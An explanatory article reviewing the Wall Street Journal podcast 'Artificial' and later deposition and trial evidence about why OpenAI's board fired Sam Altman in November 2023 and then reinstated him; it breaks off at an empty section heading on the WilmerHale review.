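# "Artificial: The OpenAI Story" on the Firing and Return of Sam Altman

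## What is the series, and what does it say happened?

*Artificial: The OpenAI Story* (2023) is a four-part podcast series by The Wall Street Journal about OpenAI, the company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Kate Linebaugh hosts the series, which ran in the paper's podcast *The Journal* from 3 December 2023 to 14 January 2024. The last episode, "Behind Sam Altman's Firing", was reported by the paper's Deepa Seetharaman, Keach Hagey and Berber Jin. It covers the five days in November 2023 when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then took him back.

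The first three episodes cover OpenAI's history before the firing. Episode 1 starts with a dinner in 2015, after which a group of Silicon Valley figures founded a nonprofit laboratory to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine at least as smart as a human. Episode 2, "Selling Out", follows the language models up to GPT-3, their cost and Microsoft's billion-dollar investment. It closes with eleven employees leaving around the end of 2020, some of them to found the rival company Anthropic. Episode 3 is about ChatGPT. In the trailer, *Introducing*, the Wall Street Journal told listeners that OpenAI's leaders "would compromise nearly every one of their founding ideals". The series has therefore presented its thesis before Episode 4 begins, that a laboratory set up to resist commercial pressure gave in to it. But the reporters' findings about the firing itself mostly concern whether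 Altman told his colleagues the truth.

### A nonprofit board over a for-profit company

OpenAI relied on donations until 2019, when it set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money. OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed multiple, 100 times the investment in the first round, and everything above that went to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. Everyone who invested or worked there signed an agreement that OpenAI's charter came first, even at the expense of their own stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and only directors without one could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

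This gave a handful of people unusual power over a very valuable company. Microsoft, whose investment passed $13 billion by 2024, had no seat on the nonprofit board, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*. Altman used to advertise the arrangement. In Episode 2, transcribed by Podchaser, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman recalls that Altman introduced him to the staff as a new director and asked what he would do if Altman did not handle AI responsibly enough. "I'd fire you," said Hoffman. Hoffman says Altman wanted the staff to know that the board held him to account.

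By November 2023, Hoffman and two others from the board of eight that OpenAI listed in 2019 had left, and the board had six directors. Three worked at the company: Altman, the president and chairman Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were independent: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who had joined in 2021. The independent directors needed the vote of one insider for a majority to remove Altman, and Sutskever joined them.

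OpenAI has since adopted a new structure, which its *Our structure* dates to 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the directors of the for-profit side, which is now a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. When the change took effect, the Foundation held 26 per cent of the shares and Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent. D'Angelo still sits on the Foundation's board, as does Altman.

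### From Friday to Tuesday

On Friday 17 November 2023 Altman was in Las Vegas for the Formula One race. Around noon he opened his laptop in his hotel room, joined a video call and found four directors on the screen. Sutskever told him he was fired and that a statement would follow. In the final episode of the Wall Street Journal's *Artificial*, Seetharaman says the four gave him little explanation. Minutes after hanging up, he lost access to the laptop. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, heard the news a couple of minutes before the public did.

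OpenAI (2023) then published an announcement that gave one reason for the firing. After "a deliberative review process", the board had concluded that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered its work. The directors gave no example and did not name a subject, so nobody outside could tell whether they meant money, safety or something personal. Hagey calls that a problem "regardless of whether they had the goods or not". The directors also made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, and removed Brockman as chairman but kept him as an employee. They added that a majority of the board was independent, which was true only of the four-person board that remained after the firing.

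A few hours later, Brockman wrote to the staff, "Based on today's news, I quit," in a note that Fortune's *Sam Altman out as OpenAI CEO* (2023) quoted. Three researchers resigned after him. SiliconANGLE (2023), citing a report in The Information, named them: Jakub Pachocki, the director of research; Aleksander Madry, who led a team evaluating the risks of AI; and Szymon Sidor, who had spent seven years at the company.

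Vinod Khosla, OpenAI's first venture investor, had put $50 million into the company. He says it took him less than 24 hours to conclude, by Saturday 18 November, that "there was a kooky board that was doing kooky things". He texted Altman that he did not think it was over. Others in Silicon Valley were also pressing for Altman's return, and Hagey describes their plan as turning back the clock to the moment before the call.

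On Sunday 19 November, the board instead hired Emmett Shear, a former technology executive without deep AI expertise, as interim chief executive. Two days earlier, it had called Murati "uniquely qualified" for the same job. Shear and Sutskever went to OpenAI's headquarters that evening to address the staff. Employees responded to the announcement with middle-finger emojis on the company's internal chat.

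By Monday 20 November Altman and Brockman had announced that they were going to Microsoft, nearly all of OpenAI's employees were threatening in a letter to follow them, and Sutskever had signed the letter himself.

On the evening of Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive. Toner and McCauley resigned from the board, D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever kept their places at the company but lost their board seats. The Journal also lists a non-voting board seat for Microsoft and an independent review of the firing among the terms.

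### The explanation in Episode 4

Linebaugh names three things that contributed to the firing. Sutskever had brought the independent directors a list of about twenty incidents in which he alleged Altman had misled executives. A group of senior executives had separately complained to the board that Altman set people against each other. Altman, angry about an academic paper in which Toner criticised OpenAI, had also tried to get her off the board and, the Journal reports, misrepresented another director's view in the process.

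Seetharaman says a source compared the case against Altman to paper cuts, none of which is fatal, though somebody with 25 of them starts to notice. Such a case is hard to check from outside because its strength depends on how many items there are and how solid each one is. Linebaugh acknowledges that the Journal did not know exactly what was on Sutskever's list.

The series fills part of the gap with Altman's earlier career. Jin reports that partners at Y Combinator, the startup incubator he ran before OpenAI, thought him an absent leader who put his own brand ahead of the organisation, and that they pushed until he resigned. At Loopt, his first company, employees twice urged the board to fire him for conduct they called deceptive and chaotic, but the board kept him both times. Altman has said that he recalls no employee complaints at Loopt beyond the annual review of the chief executive.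 These accounts make the directors' distrust easier to believe, but they do not show that any particular item on the list was true.

In the days after the firing, people had guessed at more dramatic causes, including a personnel matter, a business blunder or a dangerous breakthrough that Altman was hiding. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, said at a conference that he would guess it was a discovery. After their interviews, the Journal's reporters present nothing that supports that theory.

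Linebaugh explains Altman's return by saying that the directors had not realised how hard it would be to keep him fired once employees, investors and his many friends in Silicon Valley backed him. The board's silence made it harder. When employees asked at a staff meeting whether they would ever find out what Altman had done, Sutskever told them no. Hagey says that the voices of billionaires filled the gap. She ends her account of the affair with "Power is power. It seeps through," which returns to the theme of the whole series.

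### Who talked, and who did not

The three reporters spoke to dozens of people, including current and former OpenAI employees, investors, and friends and former co-workers of Altman. The series names almost none of them. Seetharaman introduces several central claims with phrases like "our understanding is", and a listener cannot tell whether a given detail came from a director, an executive with a grievance, or someone who heard it second-hand.

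Two participants in the events, Khosla and Toner, gave on-the-record interviews for this episode, and they were on opposite sides. Khosla is a better source on how investors reacted than on the board's reasons, since he says he had no idea what was going on when the news broke. OpenAI declined to make Altman available, so the episode uses audio of him from another podcast. Sutskever did not respond, though his lawyer said that some accounts of his actions were inaccurate. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the senior leadership team had been unanimous in asking for Altman's return. This seems at odds with the claim that senior executives had complained about him to the board that same autumn, and Linebaugh does not try to reconcile the two.

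The Wall Street Journal billed the episode as containing "an exclusive interview with one of the people who fired him", but Toner revealed very little. She described routine board business, such as the financial outlook and pay, and said of the weekend that the directors "knew that it would not be a joyride". She thought it better not to discuss Altman's relationship with the board. When asked whether anyone had worried that OpenAI was on the verge of AGI, she said "Pass", and she passed again when Linebaugh asked whether she had told the board about her paper.

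Toner did not explain why she was holding back until Linebaugh asked why the board had fired Altman. She then said that an internal investigation was under way and she did not want to interfere with it. She also pointed to press reports of "manipulative and power hungry behavior" in Altman's earlier jobs and of problems it had caused among OpenAI's managers. Toner, the only director who spoke on the record, endorsed these reports but added no incident of her own.

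Episode 4 never names Murati, Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, or McCauley and D'Angelo, two of the four directors who voted Altman out. Listeners hear that Shear was appointed but not that Murati had held the job since Friday. Nadella does appear in Episode 2, where Altman pitches OpenAI to him in a stairwell at a conference in Sun Valley, Idaho, in the summer of 2018, and Nadella announces the partnership a year later.

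In May 2024, four months after the series came out, the Journal's owner, News Corp, signed a multi-year deal to license its publications' content to OpenAI. The deal gave News Corp a business interest in OpenAI, which is a reason for care with the Journal's later coverage more than with these episodes.

### The later evidence

Much of this can be checked against later evidence. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the firing for OpenAI's new board and finished in March 2024. Hagey published a book, *The Optimist*, in 2025; *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an extract from it, describes her account of the firing as based on insiders. Hagey is one of the episode's reporters, so her book extends the Journal's account and is not an independent check on it. Sworn evidence came from *Musk v. Altman*, the suit Musk brought in 2024 against OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft over OpenAI's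 change from a nonprofit to a commercial company. Lawyers took depositions (sworn testimony before a trial) from people involved in the firing, and the case went to trial in Oakland in April and May 2026.

Musk wanted the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure and direct $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust. On 18 May 2026, nine jurors took two hours to decide unanimously that he had missed the three-year time limit for suing (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. The jurors answered only the questions about the time limit on the verdict form, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026).

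The court therefore never ruled on whether Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust. The case did not include a claim about whether Altman had been candid with his board in 2023. The witnesses' testimony about the firing is still better evidence than anonymous quotes, because they gave it under oath and by name, but no judge or jury has made a finding on it. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Gonzalez Rogers had already suggested that he would have a hard time there, because when the time limit ran out is a question of fact and she saw substantial evidence for the jury's answer.

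## What complaints did Sutskever and other executives bring to the board?

In Episode 4, Sutskever and a group of senior executives take complaints about Altman to the board separately. Sutskever brought a list of complaints in the autumn of 2023, and weeks of closed-door discussions with the independent directors followed. As Seetharaman understands it, he said that Altman should go only after the executives had complained too. She also mentions a private grievance, which was that Altman had told Sutskever he would set the company's research direction, then promoted another researcher to a role that seemed to include the same responsibility.

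The Wall Street Journal named neither the researcher nor the executives. Lawyers in Musk's suit later questioned Sutskever and Murati under oath about the complaints. Both confirmed that they had thought Altman was dishonest. But their answers make the case against him look narrower than it sounds in the podcast, because so much of it came from Murati.

### The 52-page memo

At his deposition on 1 October 2025, Sutskever said that he had already been talking to the independent directors about Altman when one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. He compiled a 52-page document and sent it to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley. On the first page he wrote that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying", undermined his executives and pitted them against one another. When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked what action he had thought appropriate, Sutskever answered, "Termination."

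This is probably the list Seetharaman describes. If so, she has the order wrong, since the document came out of the discussions with the directors. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’ in trial* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports similar testimony from Toner, who said a starting point was Sutskever reaching out to confide some of his concerns.

Sutskever sent the memo to every director except Altman and Brockman, using a disappearing email because he was afraid of a leak. He said that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

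Sutskever also wrote a similar memo about Brockman and sent it to the board. Musk's lawyers did not have this memo at the deposition. Sutskever's lawyer said they had never asked for it, and the two sides were still arguing about it when the session ended. Nobody in Episode 4 mentions a complaint about Brockman, although Linebaugh says the directors removed him from the board too. The second memo suggests that the directors had heard something against Brockman beyond his closeness to Altman.

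The memo about Altman largely described office conflicts, some of them old. Under the heading "Pitting People Against Each Other", Sutskever listed one between Murati and Daniela Amodei. In another, her brother Dario wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever thought these conditions were unfair, but his complaint about Altman was that he had neither accepted nor rejected them, which is indecision rather than dishonesty. The Amodeis left OpenAI with the group that founded Anthropic, so both conflicts were nearly three years old or older when the directors read about them. Another section, "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback", concerned Murati's own dealings with Altman.

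### A year of waiting

The promoted researcher was almost certainly Jakub Pachocki. In a passage of the memo about Pachocki, Sutskever wrote that Altman had lied in this affair, undermined both him and Murati, and pitted Pachocki against him. When OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked what the lie was, Sutskever said that Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. Eddy asked whether he had perceived that as lying, but his lawyer objected and Eddy moved on without an answer. Her question was fair, since a manager may give two people different impressions to avoid an argument or because he has changed his mind. Pachocki resigned within hours of Altman's firing.

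The promotion probably wasn't what first turned Sutskever against Altman. Linebaugh dates it to 2023, and Sutskever testified that by the time of the firing he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He would not call this planning, because removal had not seemed feasible. The main change in 2023 was in the board's membership. Sutskever had been waiting until "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam", and that happened when several directors left in quick succession. Seetharaman's account, in which Sutskever speaks up after the other executives complain, leaves out how long he had been considering the removal.

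Sutskever confirmed the timing in court on 11 May 2026. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof of alleged* (2026) reports that he collected evidence for about a year. He had been thinking about removing Altman for that long, but he said in the deposition that he collected the screenshots at the directors' request.

Sutskever told the jury that the way Altman behaved was "not conducive to any grand goal", including building AGI safely, according to Reuters. He also said that he felt "a great deal of ownership" over OpenAI and had not wanted to see it destroyed, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Testifies In OpenAI Trial*. Nadella, who testified the same day, had suspected jealousy and poor communication, but he was guessing, because he said the directors never gave him any details.

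Sutskever may have described his motives favorably, as people tend to do years later, and he has a reason to criticize OpenAI because he now runs a competitor, Safe Superintelligence. But he also had a financial reason to protect OpenAI. His stake was worth about $7 billion at the time of the trial, and he had said in his deposition that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. He still stood by the memo in court, which is some reason to think he believed it.

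### How much came from Murati

Eddy spent much of her time asking Sutskever how he knew what he had written. He said most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. They included her own review of Altman and, he thought, a text exchange between Altman and Brockman. She was also his source for the conflict with Daniela Amodei.

Sutskever told Molo that he had been "pretty careful" in preparing the memo. But he had not spoken to several of the people whose experiences or opinions he was reporting, including Diane Yoon, whom he described as present at meetings between Murati and Altman. "It didn't occur to me," he said, adding that he had fully believed what Murati told him.

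He had suggested in the memo that the directors talk to some of his colleagues, including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, and had listed Peter Welinder as a witness. He did not know whether anyone had followed up, and he had not discussed doing so with the other directors.

By 2025 he saw the weakness in this. When Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, he said no, but that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". He said secondhand knowledge could be very useful, but it was "an invitation for further investigation". He was conceding that parts of the memo were leads that somebody still had to check, though he did not take back the accusation or suggest that Murati had misled him.

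Murati has since made the main charges herself, in a video deposition that jurors watched on 6 May 2026. Asked whether by the autumn of 2023 she had found Altman candid and honest with her, she answered, "Not always." *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she said yes when asked whether he had undermined her and whether he had pitted executives against one another. She said her concern was Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (Khaleej Times, 2026). Her testimony is better evidence than the memo because she was describing what had happened to her, but it does not independently corroborate the items that Sutskever had taken from her.

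Murati is the only executive apart from Sutskever whom the later accounts identify as having complained. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, the summary of Hagey's book extract, she voiced doubts about Altman's leadership to board members, and then she, Toner and Sutskever began to document his actions. Sutskever told the jury that he had discussed removing Altman with her "for a long time". So a director who read Sutskever's memo and also heard from Murati was largely getting the same evidence twice.

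Only one member of the Journal's "group of senior executives" is known, though there may have been others. McGrew, Ryder, Welinder and Yoon may have had complaints of their own, but the fact that they appear in the memo does not show that they took any to the board. Sutskever had also seen some things himself, including the dispute over Pachocki's role, and the independent directors had their own experience of Altman.

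Murati's testimony helps explain a contradiction that Linebaugh did not resolve, between these complaints and OpenAI's claim that its senior leaders unanimously wanted Altman back. Murati had complained about Altman but testified that she still wanted him to remain chief executive. In testimony quoted by Techyes (2026), she described her criticism as "completely management related." "I was asking Sam to lead, and lead with clarity," she said. Sutskever wanted Altman removed, but most of his material came from Murati, who wanted Altman to manage better.

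### The GPT-4 Turbo allegation

One item in the memo, which later came up in court, concerned OpenAI's deployment safety board, an internal group that reviewed the risks of new models before release. According to Murati, Altman told her the legal department had decided that a new model did not need to go through the board. She then checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI in 2021 as its general counsel. Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath that CEO Sam Altman* (2026) quotes her testimony that what Kwon was saying and what Altman was saying were "not the same thing". AI Directory adds that she made sure the model went through the review anyway.

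Sutskever gave the incident its own section in the memo, headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB" (the safety board). All the screenshots in it came from Murati. Reports of her testimony mention only a new model, but Eddy identified it as GPT-4 Turbo when questioning Sutskever. OpenAI announced that version of GPT-4 in November 2023.

Eddy then asked Sutskever what he had known about it. He had not spoken to Kwon and did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board, so he could not have told the directors whether the company had followed the procedure he accused Altman of lying about. When she asked whether Altman had supported or opposed the review, he said he had thought he knew at the time but realised in hindsight that he did not.

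Murati had firsthand knowledge of both conversations. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth about the legal department, she said, "No." This makes the incident one of the better-supported items in the memo, but she inferred the lie from a mismatch between Altman's and Kwon's accounts. Altman might have misunderstood Kwon or treated a tentative opinion as a decision, or Kwon might have put it differently to each of them. Kwon's own account and any written advice from the lawyers would help settle what happened.

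Altman said in general terms that he disagreed with testimony depicting him as dishonest, but Ortutay and O'Brien report no answer from him about GPT-4 Turbo and none from Kwon. According to Murati, no model escaped review, so the incident bears more on Altman's honesty than on the safety of GPT-4 Turbo. It also concerns something he told an executive, whereas the board's announcement accused him of not being candid with the board.

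### Loopt and Y Combinator

Like the Journal's reporters, Sutskever also described Altman's earlier career. He wrote in the memo that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour, and that Altman had been "creating chaos, starting lots of new projects, pitting people against each other" there. Under questioning, Sutskever said he had heard this from Murati, who was passing on a conversation with Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer. Sutskever had not asked Lightcap about it. He also wrote that the payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman. That claim came from Murati too, and Sutskever had not asked Brockman about it.

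Jin's account of Y Combinator in Episode 4 agrees with the memo that colleagues wanted Altman out, but it gives different reasons. The partners complain that he was absent and promoted himself ahead of the organisation. They do not accuse him of setting people against each other, which is the accusation Sutskever and Murati made at OpenAI. Murati also used the phrase "creating chaos" in her testimony to describe Altman's conduct at OpenAI, according to Khaleej Times. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that she used it about Musk, which fits badly with the rest of what she said. The memo's account of Y Combinator may well have been shaped by the concerns of the people repeating it.

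Linebaugh also overstates the older material. After the passages on Loopt and Y Combinator, she describes a pattern of Altman pitting people against each other and having a loose relationship with the truth. The claim about truthfulness comes from Jin's account of the complaints at Loopt, but neither of Jin's stories describes anyone pitting people against each other. Loopt is the closer parallel to the board's complaint about candour, although the episode gives no specific example of deception there.

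Altman has said he recalls no employee complaints at Loopt outside the annual review of the chief executive, but his answer does not cover what came up in those reviews. He has also said he is a better leader than manager, which comes close to accepting some of the criticism of how he ran things, though not of his honesty. The episode includes no reply from him about Y Combinator.

Musk's lawyers again brought up criticism from Altman's earlier career at the trial, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Altman told the court that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". When Molo, one of Musk's lawyers, said that people Altman had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman replied, "I have heard people say that."

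## Why did Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo vote to remove Altman?

The three independent directors had their own reasons to distrust Altman, most of which did not depend on Murati. In Episode 4, Seetharaman says they'd had misgivings "on and off for a while" because they felt he wasn't always telling them the truth. Her main example is a quarrel over a paper that Toner published in October 2023. Toner and McCauley later gave this quarrel as one of several reasons for their votes. They had been arguing with Altman over board seats since at least April, and they had repeatedly learned of important matters from people other than him.

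### Toner's paper

Toner wrote the paper, *Decoding Intentions*, with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels for CSET, her research centre at Georgetown. It is about how governments and companies can get others to believe what they say about AI. It recommends "costly signals", statements or actions where the sender will lose money, reputation or political standing if it backs down. A company can bind itself by publicly committing to test its models, or sink money into testing facilities. It can also accept costs that fall due later, such as long-term outside checks, or pay up front for something that may earn the money back, such as models whose workings are easier to interpret.

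In a case study on large language models, Toner and her co-authors credited two companies with going beyond public statements: OpenAI, for publishing a "system card" about GPT-4 when it launched the model, and Anthropic, for delaying the release of its chatbot, Claude. But they also criticised how OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and pointed to complaints that users could "jailbreak" its products, or get around their safety rules. Seetharaman is right that the paper criticises OpenAI and praises Anthropic, but she doesn't mention that it also gives OpenAI some credit.

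Altman told Toner that a director should not criticise the company like this. He had reason to worry because the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI at the time, according to Local News Matters (2026) in its report of her testimony. Toner told the board that she had been writing for academics and wished she had phrased things better. Sutskever largely agreed with Altman, which Linebaugh does not mention. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had thought the paper close to "obviously inappropriate" and had at one point supported removing Toner.

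Altman then spoke to the other directors one by one. The Wall Street Journal reports that he misrepresented what an unnamed independent director had said to him. That director was McCauley, who confirmed in a deposition quoted by Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, that Altman had misrepresented her as saying Toner should obviously leave. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Field and Lopatto, 2026), The Verge's live coverage of the trial, reports that Altman made this claim to Sutskever.

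This was serious because McCauley's vote could have given Altman a majority on the board. If Brockman had sided with Altman, as he had in an earlier dispute, those two and Sutskever would have needed only one more vote. Altman may have misread something McCauley told him in private, but Seetharaman says that his version "isn't true at all", as the directors realised when they compared notes.

### The fight over board seats

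Altman had tried to remove another independent director, D'Angelo, six months earlier. In April 2023, he emailed the board to say that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large. D'Angelo's company, Quora, runs Poe, an app that uses language models from OpenAI and some of its competitors. Toner said in her deposition that the email surprised her. The directors had already discussed conflicts in detail and had drawn the line at companies that trained their own frontier models, which Quora did not.

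When she pointed this out, Brockman gave another reason, saying that D'Angelo's double role as customer and director was causing communication problems inside the company. Toner got Altman to agree to raise this with D'Angelo before anyone removed him. She later found out that Altman had never tried to solve the problem and had complained to D'Angelo only about Poe's use of Anthropic's models. She concluded that Altman and Brockman were "searching for an excuse" because D'Angelo had become a more active director after the board saw a GPT-4 demonstration in summer 2022.

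Altman had some grounds for worry, since D'Angelo was running a product that competed with ChatGPT. But the stated reason changed when Toner questioned it, which probably made the directors quicker to suspect Altman in October.

The directors were also arguing about whom to add to the board. They considered four AI safety researchers: Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra. Toner agreed that Altman had dragged his feet, and said he generally proposed people with more of a commercial startup background. By the autumn the board was evenly split between insiders and independents, so one new director could have decided every disputed vote, including one on Altman's job. Hagey called it "a year-long power struggle" in an interview that TWiT's *The Optimist's Gambit* describes. Linebaugh barely mentions this struggle, but it makes the independent directors look less like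 bystanders, because they wanted another ally on the board just as Altman did.

Toner also said Altman planned to give several hundred thousand dollars to the campaign of Will Hurd, a former congressman who had left the board and whom Altman expected to rejoin it. She, McCauley and D'Angelo told Altman this seemed very inappropriate. Toner thought the idea showed "total disregard for the board's independence." Still, Altman respected the board's oversight in that he raised the plan with the directors beforehand and dropped it when they objected.

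### What the directors learned from other people

Toner gave her first long account of the firing in a May 2024 podcast interview that Fortune (2024) called a "bombshell". She said Altman could always find an innocent-sounding explanation for any single incident, but after years of this, all four directors who fired him had concluded they could not believe what he told them.

One of her examples was the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, which the directors learned about from Twitter. She said the same under oath in a video deposition that jurors began watching on 6 May 2026. According to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), Toner had seen screenshots of ChatGPT on Twitter and was not surprised that nobody had told her. She took not being told as a sign that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role".

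Shivon Zilis, who was on the board at the time, testified that the "entire board had voiced extreme concern" about the launch. Zilis has four children with Musk and was represented by his lawyers, so she is not a neutral witness. But she also considered Altman a friend and texted him her support after the firing. In Altman's defence, OpenAI released ChatGPT as a research preview, and the directors had already seen GPT-4, a more capable model. Not telling the board about the launch must have seemed much less serious at the time than it does now.

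Episode 4 does not mention the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies. According to Toner, other guests at a dinner asked D'Angelo about possible conflicts of interest between the fund and OpenAI's investors. He emailed the board to find out more, and the directors learned that Altman owned the fund. They worried that OpenAI was putting money and its engineers' time into companies whose profits might never reach OpenAI's investors. They also objected that Altman had not disclosed his stake, since he was supposed to be a director with no financial interest in OpenAI.

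OpenAI has said that Altman's ownership was temporary and that he had no financial interest in the fund. Even if that is true, the directors should not have needed a dinner guest's question to find out who owned it. But Local News Matters reports that when OpenAI considered a large energy deal with the fusion company Helion, Altman and Brockman disclosed their investments in Helion to the board and did not vote.

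Hagey's book also includes the fund among the concerns that led to the firing, according to Jawbreaker's *Unraveling the OpenAI Saga*. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" and spoke of "a pattern of behavior", according to Ortutay and O'Brien, so Lopatto goes too far in writing from the courtroom that the fund was the primary reason.

McCauley gave a similar account in a video deposition that jurors watched on 7 May 2026. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that the board had "buckets of concerns" about Altman: his resistance to oversight, his lies, and complaints from senior leaders. She spoke of "repeated crisis events" that stemmed from his behaviour. She said others at OpenAI were copying his dishonesty, though the board had only heard about this second-hand.

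Her deposition has the most specific list of reasons. A lawyer read out six incidents and McCauley agreed that each had played a part.

| Incident | How the directors knew |
|---|---|
| Altman delayed adding an AI safety expert to the board | They took part in the discussions |
| He said the safety board had approved three GPT-4 enhancements | He told them so, and they later found that it was untrue |
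| He did not disclose a GPT-4 test in India that had skipped a safety review | An employee told McCauley |
| He did not tell the board about ChatGPT before its release | They saw it on Twitter |
| He misrepresented McCauley's view of Toner | They compared notes |
| He misrepresented the legal department's view of GPT-4 Turbo | They saw screenshots, almost certainly Sutskever's |

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported the details about India in their April 2026 New Yorker investigation of Altman, which Zvi's *OpenAI #16* quotes at length. Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT in India without completing the review. Altman had briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it, and McCauley heard of "the breach" when an employee pulled her aside after a meeting.

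Only the GPT-4 Turbo incident clearly came from Murati. The directors could judge most of the others from their own dealings with Altman, so their case was stronger than Sutskever's memo. Their case was also closer to the charge in their announcement. But McCauley was agreeing to a lawyer's list two years later, which is weaker evidence than a list she had written herself. Three of the items are alleged falsehoods and two are things Altman failed to mention. The delay over the safety expert may have been only a disagreement about who should join.

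### D'Angelo's reasons

Very little is known about why D'Angelo voted as he did, and what is known comes from other people. Heath names Toner and McCauley among the people whose depositions the court unsealed in January 2026, but not D'Angelo, and press coverage of the trial does not mention him as a witness. He was probably the director who asked Sutskever for screenshots, his email exposed Altman's ownership of the Startup Fund, and Altman had tried to remove him. If Toner's summary is accurate, D'Angelo too had stopped believing Altman.

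D'Angelo's commercial conflict of interest would not explain the other three votes to remove Altman, although Marcus recalls that a popular theory on X in the days after the firing blamed it for the whole affair. D'Angelo also helped to negotiate Altman's return, according to Ben's Bites' *A profile of Adam D'Angelo, who will remain on OpenAI's board*, which would be odd if he were trying to cripple a competitor. He may have had mixed motives, and only his own testimony could settle that.

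### A dangerous discovery, or AI safety?

Later evidence has not supported Musk's guess that OpenAI had discovered something dangerous. None of the six incidents involves a secret breakthrough, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever did not describe one in the testimony the press has reported. After leaving the board, Toner wrote that the directors "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work" (Fortune, 2023).

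Safety still had something to do with the vote. Four of McCauley's six incidents concern it. Where they involve a particular model, she objects to what Altman said or failed to say, not to what the model could do. Toner testified that he did not give the board "candid and complete information about the safety risks" of OpenAI's products. The directors were supposed to be able to stop the company from doing something dangerous, and they depended on Altman to tell them what it was doing. McCauley said they had "real doubts" that they could trust what he told them, at a time when the stakes "were going to get a lot higher". So they could regard GPT-4 as fairly harmless and still not want to rely on Altman's word about its successors.

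David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, made a similar argument as an expert witness for Musk. He said a nonprofit's board could not accept a chief executive releasing a model without a safety review and falsely saying it needed none, even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer was charging $1,500 an hour and assuming facts that Musk's lawyers still had to prove, including that GPT-4 Turbo had skipped its review. Toner also testified that it had, according to Local News Matters, but this conflicts with Murati's account.

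The directors' views on AI probably affected how seriously they took these incidents. Toner spends most of her time at CSET on the "catastrophic risks" of AI. A director who thought of OpenAI as an ordinary software company might not have objected to an unreported test in India.

### Criticism of the process, and Altman's reply

The directors had a plausible case, but they did little to test it. Field and Lopatto report Toner's testimony that, before the firing, the directors had not heard Altman's or Brockman's side, pulled either man's personnel file, or asked Microsoft or any other investor for its views. According to Robertson and colleagues, Murati, whose complaints had helped bring about the firing, testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted". Sutskever said in his deposition that the process had been rushed and the board inexperienced. These accounts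 are hard to reconcile with the "deliberative review process" in the announcement that Sutskever and the other three directors had approved.

Sutskever's fear that Altman would put a stop to the discussions explains why the directors did not confront Altman weeks earlier. It is a weaker reason for not hearing him at all, because they could have asked him about the incidents on the last day, before they voted. They hardly needed his account to know that nobody had told them about ChatGPT. But his explanation could have mattered for the Startup Fund and his conversation with McCauley, where much depends on what he understood and intended.

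Altman testified to the jury on 12 May 2026. Lopatto (2026) reports that on the call, he had told the directors that "this is a terrible way to execute it", and they replied that it was too late to stop. Molo opened his cross-examination by asking whether Altman was completely trustworthy, and Altman said, "I believe so," according to Bloomberg. Ortutay and O'Brien do not report him answering any of the directors' specific complaints.

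Farrow and Marantz report a less guarded reply from a tense call after the firing, when the directors pressed Altman to acknowledge a pattern of deception. People on the call remember him saying, "I can't change my personality." Altman does not recall saying it. If he did, it may have been a partial admission, or he may just have been exasperated with the people who had fired him.

### The WilmerHale review

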